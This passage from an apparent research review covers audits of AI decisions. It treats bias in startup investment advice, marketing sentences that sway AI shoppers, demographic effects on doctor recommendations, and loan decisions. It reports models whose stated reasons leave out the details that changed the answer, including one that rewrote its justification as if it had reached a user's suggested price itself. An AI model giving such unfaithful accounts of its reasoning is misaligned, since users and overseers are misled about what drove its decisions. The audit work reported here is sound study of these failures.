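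An audit can also go out of date quickly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked models how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. That model still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect was about a fifth smaller.

### The price of a marketing claim

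When a language model shops for someone, a seller can try to influence it with a sentence in the product listing. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the strength of such sentences in an audit of AI shoppers. A model chooses between two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, one of which has an added claim. The researchers then raise that product's price in steps of a few percent. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses it at a premium of g,

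price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2

For example, a best-seller claim with a price-equivalent of 13% offsets a premium of about $17 on $130 headphones. Models tend to favor the first option, so the researchers gave each product the claim equally often and put it first in half the trials. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results for headphones.

| Sentence added to one product | Share choosing it at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
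|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| A neutral sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product's listing says 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

The sentence about buyers keeping the product offsets a far larger premium than the low-stock warning does, although the warning looks stronger by the shares alone. A best-seller claim might be evidence of quality, so responding to it isn't necessarily a mistake. The response in the last row is harder to defend, because both listings give the same fact.

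The audit measures buying choices, not price recommendations. A claim worth 13% to an AI shopper wouldn't necessarily raise the price that the same model recommends by 13%. The figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Nova Micro still chose it 44% of the time, so a large price-equivalent for that model may reflect its low price sensitivity more than the effect of the claim.

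### Whether the written reasons mention the detail

A model's explanation of its recommendation may leave out the detail that changed the answer. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven models to choose among five invented family doctors and give a short reason. The researchers randomized the doctors' names, ratings, fees and other details independently, so they could measure the effect of each.

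Across 40,068 answers from language models, a woman's name raised a doctor's chance of being recommended by 2.5 percentage points. Black, Hispanic and South Asian names raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with white names. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered the chance by 20 points, so one point is worth about $5, and the name effects are equivalent to $7–$14 a visit. Yet gender or ethnicity appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons the models gave.

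A short reason could reasonably focus on bigger influences, such as the patient rating, which could change a doctor's chance by 31 points. Also, six of the seven models were small open ones, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini. Still, a patient who read the reasons would almost never have learned that names mattered.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for details that affect a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasons. One language model suggests details that might affect a decision, and software then tests each detail on pairs of cases that differ in it. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem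 for one version of the applicant and as acceptable for the other. The method discards details that models cite often, so it doesn't show how often models' stated reasons are incomplete overall.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the price the user suggested, it also rewrote its justification as though it had worked out the new price on its own.

Asking about a specific detail may reveal more. When Lee asked whether different clothes would have changed the necklace estimate, Claude Fable 5 said yes in all 24 conversations and GPT-5.6 in 69%. But Lee had already told the models that the necklace was the same and what it cost, which may have prompted them to say yes. A user would also have to suspect that the clothes had affected the estimate before asking.
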